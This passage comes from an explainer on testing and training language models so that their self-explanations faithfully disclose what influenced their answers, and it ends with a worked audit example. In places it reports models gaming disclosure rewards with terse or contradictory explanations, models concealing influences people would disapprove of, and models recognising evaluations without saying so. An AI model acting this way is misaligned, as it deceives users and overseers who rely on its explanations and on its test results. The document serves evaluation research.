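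As a remedy, Ferreira and colleagues also gave the reward model information on whether the answer changed when they swapped out the solution. It could then penalise explanations that hid reliance on the solution, and misleading explanations became less common. Other researchers have used measured influence itself as the training target.

### Training on attributions

Admoni and colleagues' Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank contains over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations by two small Llama models. For each multiple-choice question, the model gave an answer and then five explanations. The researchers computed attributions for all six texts with LIME and with layer integrated gradients, a version of integrated gradients that works on the model's embedding layer. They compared the answer's attribution with each explanation's by Spearman's rank correlation:

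$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of input tokens and $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s rank in the two attributions.

On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 8B's explanations averaged 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with integrated gradients. Explanations of right and wrong answers scored about the same. With LIME, the best of the five explanations averaged 0.32 and the worst 0.05. Some of this spread may be noise, because LIME estimates each attribution from 500 randomly altered prompts. The highest of five noisy scores will exceed the lowest even if the explanations are equally good.

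The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one. They used the explanation with the highest rank correlation as the preferred text and the one with the lowest as the rejected text. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate the best explanations without seeing the worst. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, scored with LIME.

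| Model that writes the explanation | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.182 |
| After preference training | 0.206 |
| After preference training, explaining the original model's answers | 0.202 |
| After imitating the best explanations | 0.107 |

The gain from preference training is small but larger than the reported error of about 0.002 on each score. Accuracy hardly changed, and the gain carried over to other sets of questions. But the smaller Llama model barely improved when it explained the original model's answers, so its gain depended on changes in how it answered. On a Qwen model, the best and worst scores barely moved and the median fell slightly.

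The gains also didn't carry over to other attribution methods. Training with integrated gradients raised the smaller model's score on that method from 0.367 to 0.419, but its LIME score went from 0.194 to 0.192. Admoni and colleagues conclude that self-consistency has several dimensions and that each method measures a different one. They argue that the models didn't exploit quirks of a method, because cosine similarity, which wasn't used in training, also improved, by up to 92.8%.

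That argument is weak because cosine similarity and rank correlation use the same LIME attributions, so a quirk of LIME could raise both. The 92.8% gain was also small in absolute terms, from 0.011 to 0.021.

Admoni and colleagues found that LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same explanation first in about 20% of cases and shared about 60% of their top three. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree just as often, although the paper calls this moderate agreement. A pair that LIME labels best and worst is therefore close to a random pair under integrated gradients, which explains why the training didn't transfer. The two methods may measure different things, but if both tracked faithfulness even roughly, their rankings should agree more often than chance. The safest conclusion is that the training improved agreement as LIME defines it, and nobody has established that the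 explanations became more faithful.

### Training a model to name the decisive word

Attribution can also be used to write explanations. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used leave-one-out to find the word that most influenced a model's classification of a text. They then wrote three kinds of explanation. One named the word, one redacted it from the text, and one replaced it with a word that should reverse the answer. An explanation passed if the corresponding edit changed the model's answer in a new session.

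For a 13-billion-parameter model that classified the sentiment of social media posts, training raised the pass rate from 14% to 26% for naming, from 11% to 20% for redacting and from 30% to 60% for replacing. No one-word list could have scored much higher than 26% for naming, because redacting even the most influential word changed the answer only 30% of the time in a sample of training texts. On pairs of sentences, however, the same model's pass rate for replacing fell from 24% to 19%.

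Training in one style also improved the others. A model trained only to name words became better at redacting and replacing them, although these tasks require a differently worded response. Training to name words in the posts also raised the pass rate by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and by 4 on news topics.

Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had merely learned tricks for passing the test. As evidence against this, they note that the trained model chose different words for different tasks: "hate" and "can't" for sentiment, "Iraq" and "Google" for news. But any reader would choose such words, so the model may only have become better at guessing.

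To test whether a model has learned about itself or has only become better at spotting important words, a tester can compare how well the model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how removing part of an input would change their own output and each other's. The results gave some evidence that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. Llama was the weaker explainer overall, so if general skill at spotting important words explained the results, Qwen should have predicted both models best.

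### Rewarding a mention only when the factor mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained on behaviour instead of attributions. They inserted either a single word or someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question. Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changed the model's answer and 0 if it didn't, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentioned the insertion and 0 otherwise. The reward is

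$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{if } M \neq I \end{cases}$$

The insertion influenced the model's answer in half of the training cases, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn an average reward of only 0.5. The researchers held the answer fixed and applied the training signal only to the explanation, because otherwise the model could have earned rewards by changing its answer.

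The researchers measured the result with the phi coefficient, which here is the correlation between whether something influenced the model's output and whether the explanation mentioned it. The "new questions" in the table come from datasets they left out of training.

| Insertion, model | Before training | After training | After training, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
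| Opinion, Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Word, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Word, Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Both models learned to disclose opinions selectively, and this carried over to new questions, especially for Qwen. The same skill with inserted words hardly carried over. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was also weak. The clearest evidence of any transfer was a correlation of 0.178 for Llama, but the paper's text and results table differ on which kind of insertion the model was trained on.

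Cheah and colleagues checked whether the trained models gamed the reward by copying more of the prompt or by writing shorter explanations. The models didn't copy noticeably more, but their explanations were shorter, particularly when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention an influence wrongly, and also give the reader less context.

A model can easily earn the reward without giving a real explanation, because a program checks only whether the inserted word appears. In one published example, a man called Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the question asks what he will want to do next. The researchers inserted the odd word "tutorially" into the option about giving organised directions, and Llama switched to the option about making sure the directions were accurate. After training, Llama used "tutorially" in its explanation while dismissing the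 first option, but it also wrote that Remy wouldn't worry about accuracy, which contradicted the answer it was supposed to explain. It still earned the full reward, although it never stated that the word had changed its answer.

The measure of influence can also go out of date, because training can change how the model answers. The researchers determined which insertions mattered only once, before training. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels.

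### Stating what the answer relied on

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) targets the text that a user reads. The researchers told each model to end its answer with a line that begins "RELIED ON:" and names any supplied information that the answer depends on, or says "none". They then asked the question four more times without the information. A suggestion counts as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one of the four runs without it. It counts as non-influential if the model did not adopt it, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of those four runs.

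The score, balanced accuracy, averages two rates: how often the model discloses information that influenced its output, and how often it leaves out information that didn't. A model that always discloses, never discloses or guesses at random scores 0.50.

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 1,708 questions to which a user had added a tentative suggestion. When the suggestion influenced the answer, nine of the models disclosed it in only 1 to 31% of cases. The table shows six of the eleven models.

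| Model | Discloses an influential suggestion | Wrongly discloses a non-influential one | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

GPT-5 mini would score highest on a cue test that counts only cases where the cue influenced the answer, yet a user learns very little from its disclosures. The models rarely disclosed the influence elsewhere in their replies either. Suggestions seldom swayed these models, so each disclosure rate in the first column is based on 126 to 396 cases.

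The researchers' training method, CREDIT, keeps a model's own reasoning and answer and rewrites only the last line to match the measured influence. In the running example, a model that answered B only because the user suggested it would learn to write that it relied on the suggestion and wouldn't have answered B without it. The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B on a smaller set of questions.

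| Version of Qwen3-8B | Discloses when influential | Wrongly discloses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Told to name only information that changed its answer | 4% | 3% | 0.51 |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 22% | 22% | 0.50 |
| Trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning: final line | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| The same model: reasoning | 80% | 32% | 0.74 |
| CREDIT | 86% | 14% | 0.86 |

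The model trained on shuffled labels learned the format but not which suggestions mattered, so CREDIT's gain must come from having the correct labels. Training the model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning worked in the reasoning, but the final line was still no better than chance, even when the researchers excluded that line from the training. Someone monitoring the reasoning would learn that the user's remark had shaped the answer, but the user would not. Similarly, Cheah and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, but those models still didn't mention the insertion in their explanations.

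Zhou and colleagues also tried a reward like Cheah and colleagues', and it left Qwen3-8B at 0.51. They had not balanced the cases, and about 79% were non-influential, so the model could get most of the reward by never disclosing anything. The failure is weak evidence about the original method, but it shows why balancing the cases matters.

### What a pass means once the test is the target

Goodhart's law is the usual warning about such training: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses it with a simple model:

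$$M = G + \xi$$

The measured score is $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the real goal, in this case an explanation's faithfulness, and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between the score and that goal. If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average faithfulness accounts for half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean, so choosing explanations by score still helps. But if very large discrepancies are more common than very large values of $G$, the highest scores come mostly from discrepancies, and among those scores a higher one can go with lower faithfulness.

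Tests that delete words can greatly overrate an explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes a method that changes a model's output only when words are missing. On film reviews, randomly chosen words scored 0.65 for comprehensiveness on a model modified this way, while LIME's words scored 0.38 on the unmodified model.

A real gain should also show up on a test that wasn't used in training, provided that the new test doesn't share the old one's weakness. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searches for the lists of important words that score best on two measures, then scores those lists on four others. The lists scored well on three, but random lists did best on the fourth, which the paper attributes to a flaw in that measure. These results are only partly reassuring, since all the measures assume that changing important words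 should have a large effect on the output.

A tester scoring disclosures should first check whether a simple rule could earn the same score. For example, a model could disclose a suggestion whenever its answer matches it. This rule uses no information about what the model would have said without the suggestion, yet its balanced accuracy was 0.76 to 0.89 in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, about as good as CREDIT's. Testers can rule it out by scoring only the answers that match the suggestion, where the rule gets exactly 0.50. On those answers, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77. The gain is smaller than the headline figure, but the rule can't explain it.

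Another shortcut is to judge from the question whether the model would have needed help. A classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer predicted whether the suggestion influenced the model with an AUROC of 0.78, and adding the model's disclosure raised this to 0.87. The disclosure therefore adds information, though much of what it reports can be predicted without it. Zhou and colleagues claim that the disclosures are accurate, not that the model introspects. When the trained model drafted the disclosure in its reasoning, its final line contradicted the draft 26% of the time, up from 2% before training.

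Testing a trained model on new kinds of cue helps show whether it has learned to recognize influence or only a particular form of words. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions, its balanced accuracy on answers from a search tool fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either the user or no one as the influence. Training on four kinds of information fixed this, and the improvement partly carried over to other kinds. The score for an answer hidden in the question's metadata rose from 0.51 to 0.75. However, the score rose only from 0.74 to 0.78 with a differently worded tag, and it barely changed for answers placed in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

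The tester also has to remeasure influence on the trained model, as Zhou and colleagues did, because training may have made the old labels wrong. Using a different test matters more than using new questions. If preference training on attributions makes explanations more faithful, the trained model should also get better at mentioning a remark that changed its answer and omitting one that didn't. Admoni and colleagues checked accuracy, plausibility and other attribution scores, but they didn't test for this.

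Explanations are hardest to check when a model has a reason to hide an influence. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained on several goals at once might explain itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of its real reasons. Ferreira and colleagues' math book creates that conflict, because an honest explanation has to admit to breaking an instruction. Trivia questions with a harmless suggestion don't create it, so a high score on them is poor evidence that a model would disclose an influence it had reason to hide. Zhou and colleagues point out that the same labels could even be used to train a model to conceal its influences, since they identify which ones to leave out.

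## How can attribution and self-report tests be used together?

A tester can use attribution to find parts of the prompt that may have influenced the output, remove those parts to confirm that they did, and then read the explanations to see which parts the model gives as reasons. Attribution covers every part of the prompt, whereas a cue test covers only the cues the tester thought of. The later steps are useful because attribution scores can be wrong and don't show what an explanation says.

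Working in this order limits the harm from a bad attribution. If a part gets a falsely high score, removing it will change nothing, and the tester will have wasted only a few runs. A falsely low score does more harm because the tester may never remove that part. It is safer to rank the parts with two methods that fail in different ways and remove everything that either ranks highly.

### A worked audit

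The numbers in this example audit are invented. A user asks an open model which culture, "once known as the temple-mound builders", lived mainly on "maize and squash". The user adds "I think the answer is B" and "Thanks in advance". The correct answer is A, Mississippian, and B is Hohokam. The tester hasn't noticed that the prompt also contains a metadata tag listing B as correct. The model answers with a letter and then explains its choice.

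The tester measures B's lead over A, which is 2.1. If C and D have almost no probability, this lead gives B a probability of 89%. Harmless changes, such as an extra comma, move the lead by up to 0.2, so the tester treats effects of that size as noise. *Necessary or Sufficient?* shows why such controls matter. It asked models to rate risky prompts and found that swapping the top-cited risk for a different kind changed the rating 71% of the time, but swapping it for another example of the same kind still changed it 31% of the time.

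Next, the tester computes two attributions and removes each part in turn.

| Part of the prompt | Shapley value | Gradient times input | B's lead without it | B's probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "once known as the temple-mound builders" | −1.5 | −1.2 | 3.6 | 97% |
| "maize and squash" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 88% |
| The user's remark | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 75% |
| The metadata tag | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 75% |
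| "Thanks in advance" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 89% |

The Shapley values rank the two cues highest, while the gradient ranks the temple-mound phrase highest, so the tester also removes these three parts in pairs. Removing the phrase with either cue gives a lead of 2.6, as expected from the single removals. Removing both cues gives a lead of −1.9, and the model answers A. The cues' separate effects add up to 2.0, but their joint effect is 4.0, so they overlap. A cue test that removed only the remark would have left the answer at B, so it would have recorded no influence and also missed the tag.

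Finally, the tester sends the original prompt 100 times in new conversations, because one explanation might omit a reason by chance. The model answers B in 89 of them. The tester counts a part of the prompt only if an explanation gives it as a reason for B, not if it only repeats the words. The temple-mound phrase appears as a reason in 80 explanations, maize and squash in 71, the remark in 62, and the tag and the thanks in none.

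| | Most explanations give it as a reason | Few or no explanations do |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it, alone or in a pair, lowers B's lead | Disclosed: the user's remark | Omitted: the metadata tag |
| Removing it makes no clear difference | Falsely credited: "maize and squash" | Rightly silent: "Thanks in advance" |

The temple-mound phrase fits none of these cells. It influenced the answer and the explanations mention it, but they present it as a reason for B when it counted against B. A tester who recorded only the size of each effect would have marked it as disclosed.

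### What each cell means

Citing the same factor can be accurate for one model and inaccurate for another. In the bake-sale question that Matton and colleagues used, GPT-4o incorrectly cited the men's tasks as an influence on its answer. GPT-3.5 also cited the tasks, but correctly, because they had an effect of 0.37 on its answer. Both models omitted the men's wealth, although it affected both answers. Both correctly omitted what the men had signed up to do, which had little effect on either answer.

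A model's explanation may correctly name the remark as an influence but be wrong about how it worked. The remark also puts the letter B in the prompt, and the letter alone could have affected the answer.

An omission shows that the explanation is incomplete, which Zaman and Srivastava distinguish from unfaithful. Whether it is also unfaithful can depend on what it does say. In this audit, "I relied only on the archaeology" would be false, whereas a list of archaeological facts would mislead the reader without saying anything false about the model.

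False credit needs a further check, because the model may know from training that the Hohokam grew maize, and deleting "maize and squash" from the question doesn't remove that knowledge. Using a prompt without either cue, the tester could change the diet to seals and whales and see whether B's lead changes. If it doesn't, the claim that the diet favoured B has little support.

Leaving out an unimportant part is the weakest evidence of the four, since a model can do this by saying very little. Zhou and colleagues therefore report omission and false-attribution rates separately.

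The boundaries between cells are partly a matter of judgement. *Biases in the Blind Spot* counts a factor as unmentioned if the model cites it in at most 30% of the cases where it changed the decision. The paper also makes its test for influence stricter as the number of candidate factors grows, because some of them will seem to matter by chance. An audit that tests many parts of a prompt needs the same correction.

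### When attribution and removal disagree

If a part of the prompt has a high score but removing it changes little, it may overlap with another part, or the attribution may be wrong. Removing pairs can reveal an overlap, but not if three parts are each enough to produce the answer, so the tester should also remove all the high-scoring parts together. If that changes nothing either, the attribution is probably wrong. If the answer changes, restoring each part separately shows which ones can produce the original answer without the others. Attribution reduces the number of pairs to test, since a prompt with 20 parts has 190 pairs, while its three highest-scoring parts have only three.

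Conversely, a part of the prompt can get a low attribution score even though removing it changes the answer. This can happen because a gradient has levelled off or because the shortened prompt is strange. To rule out the second cause, the tester can replace the part with something neutral, such as "I'm not sure of the answer" in place of the user's remark. If the answer still changes, the removal result is more trustworthy than the score because it measures what the model did.

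Keeping only one part of the input and removing that part can also give different results. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) studies models that explain their answers in English when the input is in another language. Sometimes the words they cited supported the answer well on their own, but removing those words made little difference. The paper interprets this as a sign that the explanations summarise the text without reflecting the cues the model used. The user's remark in the audit fits the same pattern, since the remark can produce B without the tag, and the model still answers B when the remark is removed. Yet the remark did influence the answer. The pattern shows only that something else in the input could also have produced the answer, and removing parts in pairs can identify what.

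### Studies that compared both on the same cases

*Necessary or Sufficient?* tests three Claude models, GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each matched 100 invented clients with financial advisers and named the three client details that had mattered most. The researchers then changed each detail and recorded how often the choice of adviser changed. In 57.6% of responses, an unnamed detail affected the choice more than the weakest of the three named details did. This happened in 25.8% of responses to the risky prompts.

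Some of this is chance, because each score came from only three trials and each client had 15 unnamed details, any of which could score highly by luck. But chance doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.4 did better when it reasoned more. The researchers also measured influence by keeping one detail at a time and hiding the rest. By this measure, the share of responses that left out a stronger detail fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest effort. The paper recommends treating explanations as "testable claims", which suits the combined audit.

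In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) put attributions and self-explanations into the same format. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how much each kind of explanation improved GPT-5-mini's predictions.

| What GPT-5-mini saw | Gain in exact matches, percentage points |
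|---|---|
| The sentence with the highest attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The token with the highest attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Attribution evidence reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The chains of thought helped most, but largely because they contained information about the passage. Llama's chain of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 on average. The results are more useful as advice on how to report an audit. Whole sentences helped the predictor far more than single tokens did, and much of the benefit disappeared when a language model rewrote the evidence more fluently.

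### Is the explanation enough to account for the answer?

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Nguyen and colleagues argue that targeted tests, such as cue tests, detect only failures that involve features chosen in advance, and that attribution tests, such as CC-SHAP, compare scores without assessing the text of the explanation. Their sufficiency test avoids both problems by having the model write alternative inputs that fit its explanation.

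For an input $x$, an output $y$ and an explanation $e$, the condition is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid e)\, p(y \mid x')$$

Each $x'$ is an input that could have the same explanation, and $p(x' \mid e)$ is how likely that input is, given the explanation. The right-hand side is the model's average output over all the inputs that fit the explanation. The researchers estimate this average by running the model on the alternative inputs it wrote, then compare the outputs with the original output.

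Suppose the explanation in the audit is "The Hohokam grew maize, so the answer is B". The model might write alternative questions about Hohokam farming, with the same answer options but without the remark or the tag. If it gives B an average probability of 35% on these, compared with 89% on the original, the explanation is insufficient. The tester has found an omission without needing to suspect the remark. The result doesn't identify what is missing, but an attribution can suggest which parts of the prompt to check.

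The result depends on which alternatives the tester allows. Suppose two inputs have the same explanation but different outputs. If only the original input counts as possible, the average output equals the original and the explanation is sufficient. If both count, the average differs and the explanation is insufficient. Nguyen and colleagues regard letting the model choose the alternatives as a favourable setting, which makes the explanations' general failure more striking. Where a targeted test also applied, the results of the two tests agreed. The researchers could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's activations, which might be a less computationally intensive way to find explanations that need checking.

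An explanation can pass a sufficiency test and still be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely claimed that it added 36 and 59 by the school method, but the claim would pass because any input that fits it leads to 95. The test can show that an explanation leaves out a reason, but not that the model used the reasons it gave.

### What can an outside auditor do?

Developers and anyone using a model with downloadable weights can carry out every step. Outsiders testing a closed model can only change its input and read its explanations.

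| Access | Finding candidate parts | Confirming their influence |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Remove each part, or have another model suggest factors | Compare how often each answer appears |
| Text and log-probabilities | Also Shapley values and LIME on the answer's probability | Measure the change in B's lead |
| Weights | Also gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation | Also change the model's internal states |

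The audit requires many more model runs because log-probabilities are unavailable. Removing the remark lowers B's probability from 89% to 75%. With 100 samples of each prompt, that difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, so the tester would probably detect it. With 50 samples it is only about 1.9 times, and the tester could easily miss it. Sampling the original prompt, the five single removals and the three pairs 100 times each would take 900 responses. With log-probabilities, one run for each of the 32 combinations of the five parts would be enough, and would also give exact Shapley values.

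A method labeled black-box may still need more than a model's text. Wei and colleagues, for example, classify AttriCoT as black-box, although it can't run on services that return only text. An auditor should therefore check which outputs a method requires before planning to use it on a commercial service.

A developer could compute the gradients and share the scores. Outsiders could test those scores by removing the high-scoring parts themselves, but they couldn't tell whether the developer had left something out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that independent auditors in other industries normally draw extensively on non-public information, but even the best outside assessments of AI do not.

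Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because models may recognise a test without saying so in their reasoning. Apollo would itself benefit from such access, but the concern also applies to tests of whether explanations are faithful. A prompt with a planted cue may look like a test, and a model that recognises it might disclose the cue more readily than usual. Removing parts of real users' prompts, instead of planting cues, would reduce this risk.

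### Should explanations be judged by their usefulness?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, because the tests' assumptions don't fit language models. Repeated samples, control edits and removal in pairs address part of this objection, but a model can still rely on what it learned in training, and edited prompts may still affect it in unintended ways.

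They propose also judging explanations by whether they help people make good decisions. A model might present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor, who can check that evidence regardless of what led the model to write it. Researchers could then measure whether doctors decide more accurately, or override correct advice less often. Models could also put technical findings, such as attributions, into plain language. Hong and Roth's results are a reason for caution about that use, since the reworded evidence lost much of its value for prediction.

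Usefulness alone wouldn't be enough for an auditor, who needs to know what the model will do in other cases. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the examples of a medical recommendation that secretly rests on a spurious correlation and a legal argument that masks a learned bias. Either could seem helpful to a reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues largely agree. They call usefulness a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute", and say nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

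In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. A loan officer could have found either explanation useful, but neither gave religion as a reason, so an auditor relying on them would miss any effect it had. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed.
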